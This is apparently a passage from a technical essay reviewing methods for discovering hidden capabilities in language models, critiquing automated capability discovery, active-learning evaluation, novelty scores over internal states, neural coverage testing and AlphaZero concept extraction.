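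Lu and colleagues showcase one GPT-4o answer as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions. The task was to take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", reverse the order of the words, capitalize the first letter of each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". But capitalizing the words turns "dog" into "Dog", which leaves no lower-case "dog" to replace, so a Python program that carried out the steps literally would return exactly the same answer. Most people would probably have written "Cat", so GPT-4o's answer isn't clearly right, but the task is too ambiguous to show that the model can't follow steps in order.

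A showcased success has the opposite problem. GPT-4o had to describe a solid from three views:

- From the front, it is a square with sides of 4 units and a triangle 3 units high on top, which makes 7 units in all.
- From the side, it is a rectangle with a triangular top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall including the triangle.
- From above, it is a square with sides of 4 units.

No object can be both 7 and 5 units tall. The views are consistent only if "square base" means the solid's footprint, in which case the solid is a block 2 units high with a pyramid 3 units high on it. GPT-4o instead described a plain square pyramid standing on the ground, 3 units from base to apex, and gave the whole object a height of 5. A plain pyramid cannot have two heights, and its side view would be a triangle because it has no upright walls. GPT-4o also said that each sloping face was 3 units high, but the correct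 figure is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$. The answer is wrong on either reading, yet ACD counted it as a success and Lu and colleagues call it surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

A third example is a logic puzzle about five houses. Lu and colleagues describe it as a novel variant of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues, which they could not find online. The puzzle printed in their appendix has 15 clues and is nearly word for word the well-known zebra puzzle, with the same two answers. GPT-4o correctly answered that the Norwegian drinks water and the Japanese owns the zebra, but it had very likely seen those answers in training.

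Some answers appear to belong to other questions. Claude, as scientist, asked for a cipher made from colour words, and GPT-4o's printed answer uses animals, which the study presents as a failure to follow instructions. But the answer correctly encodes all 16 letters of the message using its own key of ten animals. Claude also asked for a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, and the printed answer discusses Ithkuil, a different one. Another task asks for a language for echolocating creatures called Resonants, and the answer describes the "Chromavores". Lu and colleagues list these last two answers as successes. Each family contains two tasks, so the most likely explanation is that the instructions for one task were paired with the answer to the other. The scores are unaffected if this happened only when the examples were printed, but some of them are meaningless if it happened earlier.

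Other failures that ACD found are real mistakes. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It gave eight symbols when asked for the next three in a pattern. Even so, the archive's labels need checking before anyone treats them as facts about the model.

### How far to trust the automated judge

For a broader check of the run with GPT-4o in both roles, Lu and colleagues showed tasks and answers to crowd workers who had used language models. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Agreement between automated and human scoring had an F1 score of 0.86, where

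$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the share of the judge's passes that people also judged to be successes, and $R$ is the share of the successes identified by people that the judge passed. *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier version of the study, reported 0.9.

A judge that passed every answer could score higher than 0.86. By this formula, it would have $R = 1$ and $P$ equal to the true success rate, so if people accepted 80% of the answers, it would score $1.6/1.8$, or about 0.89. This matters because the scorers passed about 89% of the tasks in this run. Lu and colleagues call their graphs of F1 by difficulty "class-balanced", which suggests that they corrected for this at least in those graphs. A comparison with a judge that passes everything would have shown whether the scorers did better than that.

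The human ratings are not a very reliable standard either. Workers had up to two minutes per task and earned \$0.25 for each. Their average pay of \$15.79 an hour implies that they spent about a minute reading the task, estimating its difficulty, marking the answer and saying whether it surprised them. That is enough time to judge a short story about a magic garden, but hardly enough to work out whether three projections of a solid agree. At \$0.25 per rating, the survey's total cost of \$329.25 covers at most one rating per task on average.

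The judge and people agreed least on tasks that people rated "Very Difficult". As tasks got harder, the success rate according to people fell steeply, while the rate according to the judge hardly changed. A search for hidden capabilities depends on these harder tasks, because success on an easy one would rarely reveal anything new. If the judge passes fluent but wrong answers to hard questions, ACD will report abilities that the subject doesn't have.

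The scores across clusters are consistent with this but do not prove it. GPT-4o passed every task in the clusters on contracts, recipes, metaphors and emotional dialogue, where scoring usually relies on opinion. It passed 54.8% of the tasks in the cluster on advanced mathematics, where an answer is easier to prove wrong. GPT-4o may write well and calculate badly, but the judge is the same model as the subject, so it is likely to miss some of the subject's mistakes.

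The judge also marks some correct answers as wrong. It failed GPT-4o for giving the volume of a truncated cone as $\frac{490}{3}\pi$ and for solving $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$ as 1 and −2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that the program sometimes extracts answers badly. The program passes on only the text after "Answer:", so the judge might never see the worked steps that the cone task required.

The scientist can make scoring more reliable by building a task around a known answer. For example, it can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, or generate a series with a period it has chosen. Code can then check the result without relying on anyone's opinion, even if the scientist could not have solved the task itself. Claims based on such tasks are much easier to trust, although the tasks don't cover everything people want from a language model.

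### Choosing the next test by uncertainty

ACD tests whatever the scientist proposes next. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025), the scientist instead lists capabilities in advance, and a statistical model decides which to test next. The method is called ACE, for Active learning for Capability Evaluation. Active learning means choosing each new measurement based on what is still uncertain after the earlier ones.

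Afkanpour and colleagues tried this approach on mathematics. Their scientist model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided the subject into 10 areas and then into 78 capabilities, such as polynomial factorization and Bayesian inference. It wrote problems for each capability, solved them, and checked the solutions in a separate pass. This gave 8,529 tasks, or about 109 per capability.

ACE places each capability on a map. An encoder turns its name, area and description into an embedding of 512 numbers, and t-SNE or another method reduces these to two. Capabilities with similar descriptions should then lie close together at positions $z$, and the subject's score becomes a function $f(z)$ over the map. A Gaussian process estimates this function from the few capabilities that ACE has tested so far. It rests on a kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores at two positions should resemble each other. A common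 choice is

$$k(z, z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ sets how much scores vary overall and $\ell$ how far the resemblance reaches. For an untested capability at $z_*$, the predicted score $m_*$ and its variance $v_*$ are

$$m_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top \mathbf{A}^{-1} \mathbf{y},$$

$$v_* = k(z_*, z_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top \mathbf{A}^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*,$$

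where $\mathbf{A}$ is the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ with $\sigma_n^2$ added to each entry on its diagonal. The vector $\mathbf{y}$ contains the measured scores, $\mathbf{K}$ the kernel values between tested capabilities, $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the new capability and the tested ones, and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise in the measurements. With one noiseless test and $\sigma_f = \ell = 1$, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 from the tested point and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The method is nearly ignorant of capabilities far from anything it has tested.

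Afkanpour and colleagues compare two rules for choosing the next test. ALM, named after David MacKay, picks the capability whose score has the highest variance. ALC, named after David Cohn, picks the capability whose test would most reduce the average variance of the others. ALM tends to pick capabilities at the edges of the map, where a test improves the score estimates of few others. ALC tends to avoid this.

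The scores $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the formula for the variance, so with the kernel's settings held fixed, a surprising result changes the prediction but does not affect which capability either rule picks next. The rules spread tests evenly over the map of descriptions, which helps estimate a model's average performance. A person who found something odd would instead test the same area more closely. Afkanpour and colleagues point out that a rule favouring capabilities with both high predicted scores and high uncertainty might suit a search for what a model does best, but they did not test it.

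#### Results and the smoothness assumption

In the main experiment, Afkanpour and colleagues scored OpenAI's o3-mini on all 78 capabilities, then treated the scores as unknown. They set half of the capabilities aside for testing and started ACE with two chosen at random from the other half. Prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but ALC reduced the variance faster. On an artificial problem, approximating a fading wave from 32 noisy points, ALC did better on both error and variance.

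The faster drop in variance is weak evidence, since ALC is designed to reduce variance. Prediction error is the more important measure, and ALC had no clear advantage on it in the mathematics data. Afkanpour and colleagues do not discuss a comparison with choosing capabilities at random, which would show whether active learning reduces the testing needed. Another useful comparison would be to predict that every untested capability has the average score so far, since that guess also improves with more tests and doesn't require a map.

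ACE assumes that $f$ is smooth, meaning that a model scores similarly on capabilities with similar descriptions. Afkanpour and colleagues support this with earlier findings that scores on related skills correlate, and they show that the encoder groups capabilities from the same area. But this grouping shows only that the descriptions are similar, and scores within an area can differ widely. Within algebra, o1-mini scored 0.68 on simplifying nested radicals and 0.01 on symmetric polynomials. Within combinatorics, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.79 on recurrence relations and 0.01 on Stirling numbers of the second kind, which also obey a recurrence.

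Such jumps may come from the tests as much as from the models. o1-mini scored 0.09 on abstract algebra, where Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.87, but this looks more like a problem with the format of o1-mini's answers than ignorance of the subject. All five models in the main comparison scored a perfect 1.0 on four capabilities in logic and proof, even Llama-3.1-70B, which scored only 0.48 on epsilon-delta proofs. The tasks for those four may have been very easy, or the scorer may have accepted almost any proof.

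Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 problems and their solutions by hand and found 172 of the solutions correct. o4-mini had accepted 158 of the correct solutions and rejected 7 of the 8 wrong ones. The problems came from geometry, statistics and symbolic mathematics, so the check did not cover the suspicious scores in logic. Some of the capabilities they checked, such as identifying the nets of polyhedra, are not on the published list of 78. They also found that many tasks within a capability were near copies of one another, so 109 tasks may amount to far fewer independent tests.

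Smoothness is an awkward assumption for finding hidden capabilities, even where it usually holds, because a hidden capability is often something a model does well although it fails at everything similar. If ACE has tested several neighbours and found low scores, it will predict a low score for the hidden capability too, with little uncertainty, and so is unlikely to test it. Someone could adapt the method to search for large gaps between predicted and measured scores, but they would still have to run a test to find each gap.

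### Older roots and newer versions

The archive in ACD comes from evolutionary computing. In novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, a program stops pursuing a goal and rewards whatever behaves differently from earlier attempts. A standard novelty score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest items in the archive:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest item and $d$ is a measure of distance that the researcher chooses. The idea is that a program chasing a fixed goal can get stuck, while odd intermediate results sometimes lead somewhere useful.

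A search that rewards only novelty also keeps useless oddities. Quality-diversity methods therefore look for many solutions that are both good and different. The best-known is MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune (who also helped design ACD). It divides the space of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. For walking robots, the cells might stand for different ways of using the legs. The researcher has to choose the dimensions of the grid beforehand, so the method will not add one that nobody thought of. ACD avoids a grid by leaving the comparison to GPT-4o, but it then relies on the model's judgement instead of the researcher's fixed categories.

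A separate line of research has models write the questions. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions meant to provoke harmful replies from another, and they later had models write whole evaluation sets for behaviours such as flattery. In these studies people mostly decided what to look for and the model supplied the examples. Rainbow Teaming (2024) combined the two lines of research by using quality-diversity search to collect varied attacks on a model. ACD also has the model choose what to test, so it could in principle find something nobody was looking for.

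*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a successor to ACD that also changes the subject models. It merges existing language models into new ones while a scientist model writes tasks for them. The scientist makes a task harder or easier, or writes a variant, depending on how many of the current models pass it. It must also attempt each task itself and run the scoring code, which should catch some of the kinds of fault found in ACD's archive.

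AC/DC represents each model by a list of the tasks it passed and failed. It favours models whose lists differ from those of better-performing models, so its measure of diversity depends on the models' results as well as the wording of the tasks. It compares tasks by their text embeddings, and a language model makes the final decision on whether a task is new.

Dai and colleagues measure the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. On average, groups of eight evolved small models beat one large model of the same family by 10.19% on this measure, but the large model had only one try at each question. Against an ordinary small model that also got eight tries, the groups' advantage was only 2.04%, and most of that came from one of the four model families.

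AC/DC discards tasks that no model in the population can solve. This removes impossible and broken tasks, but it would be risky in a search for hidden capabilities because it would also remove tasks that a model could solve under a different prompt. ACE has a related weakness. Its verification step removes problems that o4-mini solved wrongly, so ACE is less likely to detect when a subject is better than the scientist.

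Researchers are also developing ways to choose tests separately for each model. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a method that learns to select prompts for each model according to its strengths and weaknesses. The method saves money when testing with existing questions, but it cannot find a capability that none of those questions test.

### What a scientist model cannot propose

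ACD would probably not have found the ability to identify authors. A current model acting as the scientist might well propose asking who wrote a text, but the test also needs an unpublished text by a known author whose other work the subject was trained on. Piper could run this test because she had her own drafts. Lu and colleagues forbid the scientist to download data or read files, so it would have to write any new passage itself. It could quote a famous author from memory, but a correct answer would then show only that the subject had memorized the passage.

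The same restriction rules out many other tests. ACD's experiments covered only single exchanges in text, so they could not have revealed that a model can tell where a photograph was taken or that an ability appears over a long conversation. A person with an unusual photograph, an old school report or knowledge of a rare dialect can build tests from material that no scientist model can make up. Giving the scientist access to private documents, images and tools would help, but would carry some privacy and security risks.

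Even when the scientist model writes the right test, the filters may discard it. GPT-4o decides whether a task is interesting by comparing it with nearby tasks, so a small change of wording that brings out a hidden ability could easily look like a repeat. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites case studies that found automated research systems' assessments of novelty unreliable too. A discovery may also be new only to the scientist model. Lu and colleagues count Llama3-8B's endless loops as real discoveries for GPT-4o, whose training data ended before that model came out, but they acknowledge that people already knew small models did this.

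Using several scientists should reduce these blind spots, as the run with Claude suggests. It is uncertain how much this would help, because language models learn from much the same text and may favor similar tests. Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on versions of GPT-4o and Claude from May and June 2024, and they name reasoning models as an obvious next step. A current model would probably detect that the two views of the solid disagree, but it would still have to come up with a capability before testing for it. A search that measured novelty from the subject's activations could pick out a prompt that the scientist wrote for another reason and would never have flagged as interesting.

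## Measuring how new an internal state is

ACD measures novelty from task descriptions. Researchers who measure it from the subject model's internal states instead must first make several choices, and different reasonable choices can lead to different rankings of the same prompts.

### Which state, and new compared with what?

Early layers of a language model mostly reflect the words of the prompt, and the last layers mostly prepare the next token, so researchers looking for meaning tend to read a layer in between or fairly late. The available tools often determine which layer they read. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 because the makers of its SAE had chosen that layer, and then picked a similar depth in a second model. The very last layer is risky, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues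 found a signal that was strong a few layers from the end but weaker in the output.

The measurement also depends on which token's state is used. The final token's state can contain information from the whole prompt, but it depends heavily on how the prompt ends. Averaging the states of all tokens avoids this but dilutes any unusual state that lasts for only a few tokens. If one token out of 200 has an unusual state, the average shifts by only 1/200 as much as that token's state does.

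Normalisation matters because a few coordinates of an internal state often have much larger values than the rest and would dominate any distance. One method scales every vector to length one, which keeps only its direction, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) become identical. Another divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the archive, which makes small coordinates count as much as large ones, even if they contain mostly noise.

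The choice of archive probably matters most, because it defines what counts as familiar. A question about tide tables is new to an archive of trivia and sums but not to a model trained on web text. Comparing prompts with all the training data would be ideal, but for large language models that data is usually secret and always enormous. Most searches have to use benchmarks or their own earlier prompts instead, so a high score means only that a state is unlike those already in the archive.

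### Four novelty scores

The simplest score, adapted from novelty search, is the average straight-line distance from a prompt's internal state to the $k$ nearest states in the archive. Suppose states have only two coordinates, the archive holds (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), and $k = 2$. A prompt whose state is (0.95, 0.05) lies 0.07 from each of the first two, so it scores 0.07. A prompt whose state is (−0.6, −0.8) lies 1.75 and 1.79 from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.77. The search would keep the second prompt and probably discard the first.

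Suppose the second prompt was garbled text, such as a string of random characters. Its state is far from the others, so the score is correct, but the model has shown no ability. Every score in this section has this limitation, so a search that selects prompts by score alone will tend to collect garbled text.

Mahalanobis distance compares the new state $h$ with the archive as a whole:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)} .$$

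Here $\mu$ is the mean of the archived states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A step of a given size counts for more in a direction where the states vary little than in one where they vary a lot.

The formula fails on the example above because the three archived states lie on a straight line. They do not vary at all across that line, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The same happens in real models whenever the archive has no more states than a state has coordinates, often several thousand. The usual fix is to add a small number $\epsilon$ to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the scores are:

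| State | Mean distance to 2 nearest | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| (−0.6, −0.8), the garbled prompt | 1.77 | 17.0 |
| (0.63, 0.37), the mean of the archive | 0.45 | 0 |

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the garbled prompt's score would fall from 17.0 to 5.4, so the score depends partly on an arbitrary setting. The last row shows another weakness, which is that Mahalanobis distance treats the archive as a single group, so a state in the empty space between two groups can score as entirely familiar. The nearest-neighbour score for that state is six times the score for the first state.

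A third approach trains a small network on familiar states and uses its mistakes as the score. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, use a version in which the small network $f_\phi$ sees a token's state after the first layer, $h_t^1$, and predicts its state after the last, $h_t^L$:

$$e_t = \lVert h_t^L - f_\phi(h_t^1)\rVert_2 .$$

The small network trains while the language model writes, so its error shrinks on patterns it has already trained on and stays large on new ones. Zeng and colleagues use this to make several parallel answers to one question differ in substance, by raising the probability of words that point towards whatever the small network failed to predict. Their method steers writing rather than looking for capabilities, but it shows that prediction error can be used without storing old states or searching through them. The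 slowdown was under 5%. However, a large error can also mean that the relation between the two layers is hard to learn, and a network that keeps training can lose what it learned earlier.

The last score counts SAE features that no archived prompt has activated. If $f_j(x)$ is the greatest strength that feature $j$ reaches in prompt $x$, $A$ is the set of archived prompts and $\tau$ is a threshold, then

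$$U(x) = \big|\{\,j : f_j(x) > \tau \ \text{ and }\ f_j(a) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } a \in A\,\}\big| .$$

This score is the easiest to interpret, because someone can look up the labels of the new features. However, it doesn't count new combinations of features. If earlier prompts have separately activated a feature for Welsh and one for tax law, the first question about tax law in Welsh may score zero. The search would then miss an ability that combines familiar parts.

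### Where the idea comes from

Software testers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. This measure doesn't work for neural networks, because they run much the same lines whatever the input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten random inputs covered 100% of the code. The paper proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold. The same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons, which seemed to leave plenty of room for better tests.

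Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, and for some networks high coverage is very easy to reach. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly every neuron of one classifier. Counting each neuron separately also ignores which ones are active together.

TensorFuzz compares whole vectors of activations. It keeps a collection of inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the network. If the resulting activations lie further than a distance $L$ from their nearest neighbour among the activations of the collected inputs, it keeps the changed input and may later change it again. This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and a cut-off. Odena and Goodfellow rejected counting every new vector as new coverage because almost any input would then qualify. They often got good results from tracking only the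 network's final scores or the layer before them, and they leave the choice of activations to trial and error.

TensorFuzz uses novelty only to choose where to continue searching. After each run, a separate function checks whether the network has produced an error, such as a value that is not a number. Odena and Goodfellow tested this on a digit classifier with 98% accuracy, to which they had deliberately added a badly written calculation. None of the images in the standard dataset triggered the error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. A search for hidden capabilities also needs a separate check, but a function that recognizes an unforeseen ability is much harder to write than one that recognizes an invalid number.

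Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, used the training data as the archive. Their first measure estimates how densely the training states $a_1, \dots, a_n$ fill the space around a new state, and takes the negative logarithm:

$$\text{LSA}(h) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(h - a_i)\right),$$

where $K$ is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero. The second is for classifiers. It divides the distance from the new state to the nearest training state of the same predicted class by the distance from that training state to the nearest one of any other class. This second measure doesn't carry over easily to a language model, which has no fixed set of classes.

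Surprise was good at detecting images altered to fool a classifier, with an AUC of up to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.95 on small photographs. Kim and colleagues warn against maximizing surprise, because a traffic sign has high surprise for an animal classifier but is irrelevant to how well it classifies animals. They therefore set an upper limit on surprise and try to cover the range below it evenly. The same kind of limit would remove much of the garbled text from a search of a language model, but nobody knows in advance where to set it.

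Computing time is a further problem. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) point out that the number of distances grows with the square of the amount of data. Comparing 100,000 prompts with an archive of 100,000 would require ten billion distances. Their program produces the same results in up to 97% less time, and they reproduced some of the original findings on handwritten digits.

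### Does coverage find faults?

Higher coverage mostly does not indicate a better test set, at least for image classifiers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its conclusion in the title. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and compared a sophisticated form of coverage with the share of images designed to cause errors. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to have a smaller share of these images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults and also found coverage a poor indicator. In that study, coverage based on the distance-based form of surprise had no significant correlation with faults for any model or dataset.

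*D-Score* (2023) summarizes earlier evaluations in which raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. The loss of naturalness matters more for finding capabilities, because an unnatural prompt is a poor starting point for discovering a useful capability. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports a slightly more favourable result. It followed up a study in which coverage was a worse guide than gradients, which show directly how to change an input to cause an error. Training against errors found with gradients did not repair the errors found with coverage, so coverage may find fewer faults but partly different ones.

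In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" to "Htow", and the other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" to "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, the texts that caused wrong answers should add clearly more coverage than the texts that didn't.

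Harmful changes to the texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless ones, according to Ren and colleagues. Averaging their results table gives a slightly smaller gap, about 0.23 percentage points. For the models that, like Llama-2, only continue text, the share of neurons pushed outside their usual range rose by 21.6 points with harmless changes and 22.1 points with harmful ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new. Using coverage to guide the creation of misleading texts increased their number by less than 5%.

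Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made of many slightly altered copies of a few of them. Coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. It also correctly ranked sets by how balanced their categories were in 30 of 33 cases.

This study may understate what internal states can reveal. Ren and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, which would dilute the effect of one misspelled word, and a misspelling that flips a classifier's answer is very different from an unsuspected skill. Still, the result fits the research on images. Coverage is a reasonable way to check that a set of prompts is varied, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the prompts with the newest states to be the most revealing.

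### Mapping benchmarks onto features

Bohacek and colleagues used SAE features to find out what existing benchmarks leave untested. Their method, Competency Gaps, runs every benchmark question through a model with an SAE attached and records how strongly each feature, which they call a concept, responds. For concept $c$ and question $x_i$, the score is the average strength over the question's tokens:

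$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_{j} f_c(x_{i,j}) .$$

A concept's coverage in a benchmark is its total score divided by the average total for all $n$ concepts:

$$\text{coverage}(c) = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'}\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c',i}} .$$

A value of 1 is average, and a value near 0 means that the benchmark hardly touches the concept. The model's performance on a concept is its average mark $m_i$, between 0 and 1, with each question weighted by how strongly the concept responds to it:

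$$\text{performance}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}} .$$

If a concept has strength 0.3 on a question the model gets right and 0.1 on one it gets wrong, the concept's performance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Bohacek and colleagues average both scores over the benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally.

The method was applied mainly to Llama 3.1 8B, on ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A few concepts, including English football and the start of a new conversation, got most of the coverage. Concepts about the assistant, such as keeping professional boundaries in role play or referring back to what the user said, got very little. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and one about regulatory compliance. All but one of the benchmarks missed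 at least 30% of the dictionary.

Some of these omissions are harmless, since a mathematics test need not cover cooking. It is more surprising that AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, did not activate a concept described as the need to assess evidence thoroughly and objectively. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected the missing concepts that seemed relevant to each benchmark. "Under-represented" concepts are defined as the lowest tenth of those that are not missing, so every set of benchmarks will have some, however broad their coverage.

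The model did best on concepts related to programming and willingness to help. It did worst on politely refusing requests, maintaining boundaries, dates and durations, palindromes, the addition sign and appeals to intuition. Bohacek and colleagues note that several of these match known weaknesses of language models, which the method found without anyone specifying them in advance.

The performance scores measure how often the model answers benchmark questions correctly while a concept is active, which may have nothing to do with the model's skill at that concept. For example, if the feature for polite refusal is active during hard logic questions, the model will get a low score for refusal even if it refuses requests well. One of the weak concepts is adjusting image contrast, which a text-only model cannot do. Bohacek and colleagues found that editing scripts, tutorials and similar text had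 activated this concept.

They checked the method in three ways:

- They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. The scores hardly moved, with standard deviations of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. This shows that the results don't depend on a few questions, but it cannot show that the labels mean what they appear to mean.
- They removed the questions most closely tied to the strongest concepts, and the median performance fell by 0.6%. Removing those tied to the weakest concepts raised it by 1.3%. Something like this was bound to happen, because the method calls a concept strong when the model does well on its questions.
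- They analysed Llama's results with the internal states and SAE of a different model, Gemma 2 2B. The overall distributions were similar, and both versions found weaknesses in mathematics and in handling time.

Bohacek and colleagues take the third result as a sign of stability. It also means the method can be useful for models without an SAE. But if another model's features give much the same results, those results may mostly reflect the text of the questions, which is the same for both models, rather than anything particular to Llama's internal states. A stronger check would be to write new questions about a supposedly weak concept and see whether the model fails them.

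The missing concepts are more useful than the weak ones for finding hidden capabilities. The model represents the missing concepts, but no benchmark has exercised them, so researchers could write new prompts that do. These concepts are only candidates for hidden capabilities, since a model can represent a topic without being able to do anything with it.

### New concepts in AlphaZero

One study outside language found novel internal concepts that people could learn. The program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack.

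They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives the line of play it prefers and some inferior alternatives. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal states that separates them:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \text{ at every step } t,$$

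where $z_t^{+}$ is the internal state in the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the state in an inferior one. The inequality reverses for plans that prevent something. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, which should leave a concept with little irrelevant content.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts by testing whether each one was useful to a student, an early version of AlphaZero that did not already know it. They trained the student on positions that illustrate the concept and measured how often it then chose the full version's move in new positions. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less. The requirement that the student not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.

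The novelty filter came next. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. From each set of internal states they computed basis vectors, $u_i^{H}$ for the human games and $u_i^{A}$ for AlphaZero's, and measured how well $k$ of them could reproduce the concept:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{H}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{A}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

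When $v = (0, 1)$, with a human basis of (1, 0) and an AlphaZero basis of (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the novelty score is 1. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. They also checked that AlphaZero's games were not simply more varied. The positions in the two sets of games covered about the same number of independent directions (728 for AlphaZero, 730 for humans), but the internal states in a late layer covered more for AlphaZero's games (8,269 against 7,857).

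Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, which made a later queen sacrifice possible.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
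|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one puzzle. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The two stages used different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions. The players might have learned AlphaZero's general style as well as the particular concepts. Still, all four improved, and they described some of the ideas as new or unnatural.

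The study avoided the problem of garbled prompts because all its material came from real games by strong players. It also had an archive that represented human knowledge quite well, and a player far stronger than any human to define the right move. A search of a language model has none of these advantages, but it can more easily copy the order in which Schut and colleagues applied their filters. They tested whether a concept was useful before testing whether it was new.

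### What else makes a state look new

Many prompts have unusual internal states for uninteresting reasons, and length is one of the most common. Averages over few tokens vary more than averages over many, so very short prompts tend to lie far from the rest. If tokens varied independently, the average for a 4-token prompt would typically be ten times as far from the centre as the average for a 400-token prompt. Counting new SAE features favours long prompts instead. A feature that has a 0.1% chance of becoming active on any token will appear in about 1% of 10-token prompts and 63% of 1,000-token prompts. Dividing by length, as Bohacek and colleagues do, corrects for this but nearly erases a feature that is strongly active on only one word.

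Language and formatting cause similar problems. If the archive is mostly English, any prompt in Welsh will look new, even a request to add two and two. A table, a block of code or a missing question mark can also change the state, especially if the program reads only the final token. In a chat model, the last tokens are usually the same markers for every prompt, which reduces but does not remove this effect. Rare tokens, such as strings left over from web pages, can produce extreme states because the model has hardly trained on them.

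One remedy is to measure novelty only among similar prompts. Kim and colleagues measured surprise within each class of image, and a search could likewise compare a Welsh prompt only with other Welsh prompts of similar length and layout. Another is to score a copy of each prompt with its words shuffled. If the novelty score doesn't change, it probably reflects vocabulary or length more than anything the model computed. Ren and colleagues used harmless misspellings for the same purpose, and without them the rise in coverage would have looked like a success.

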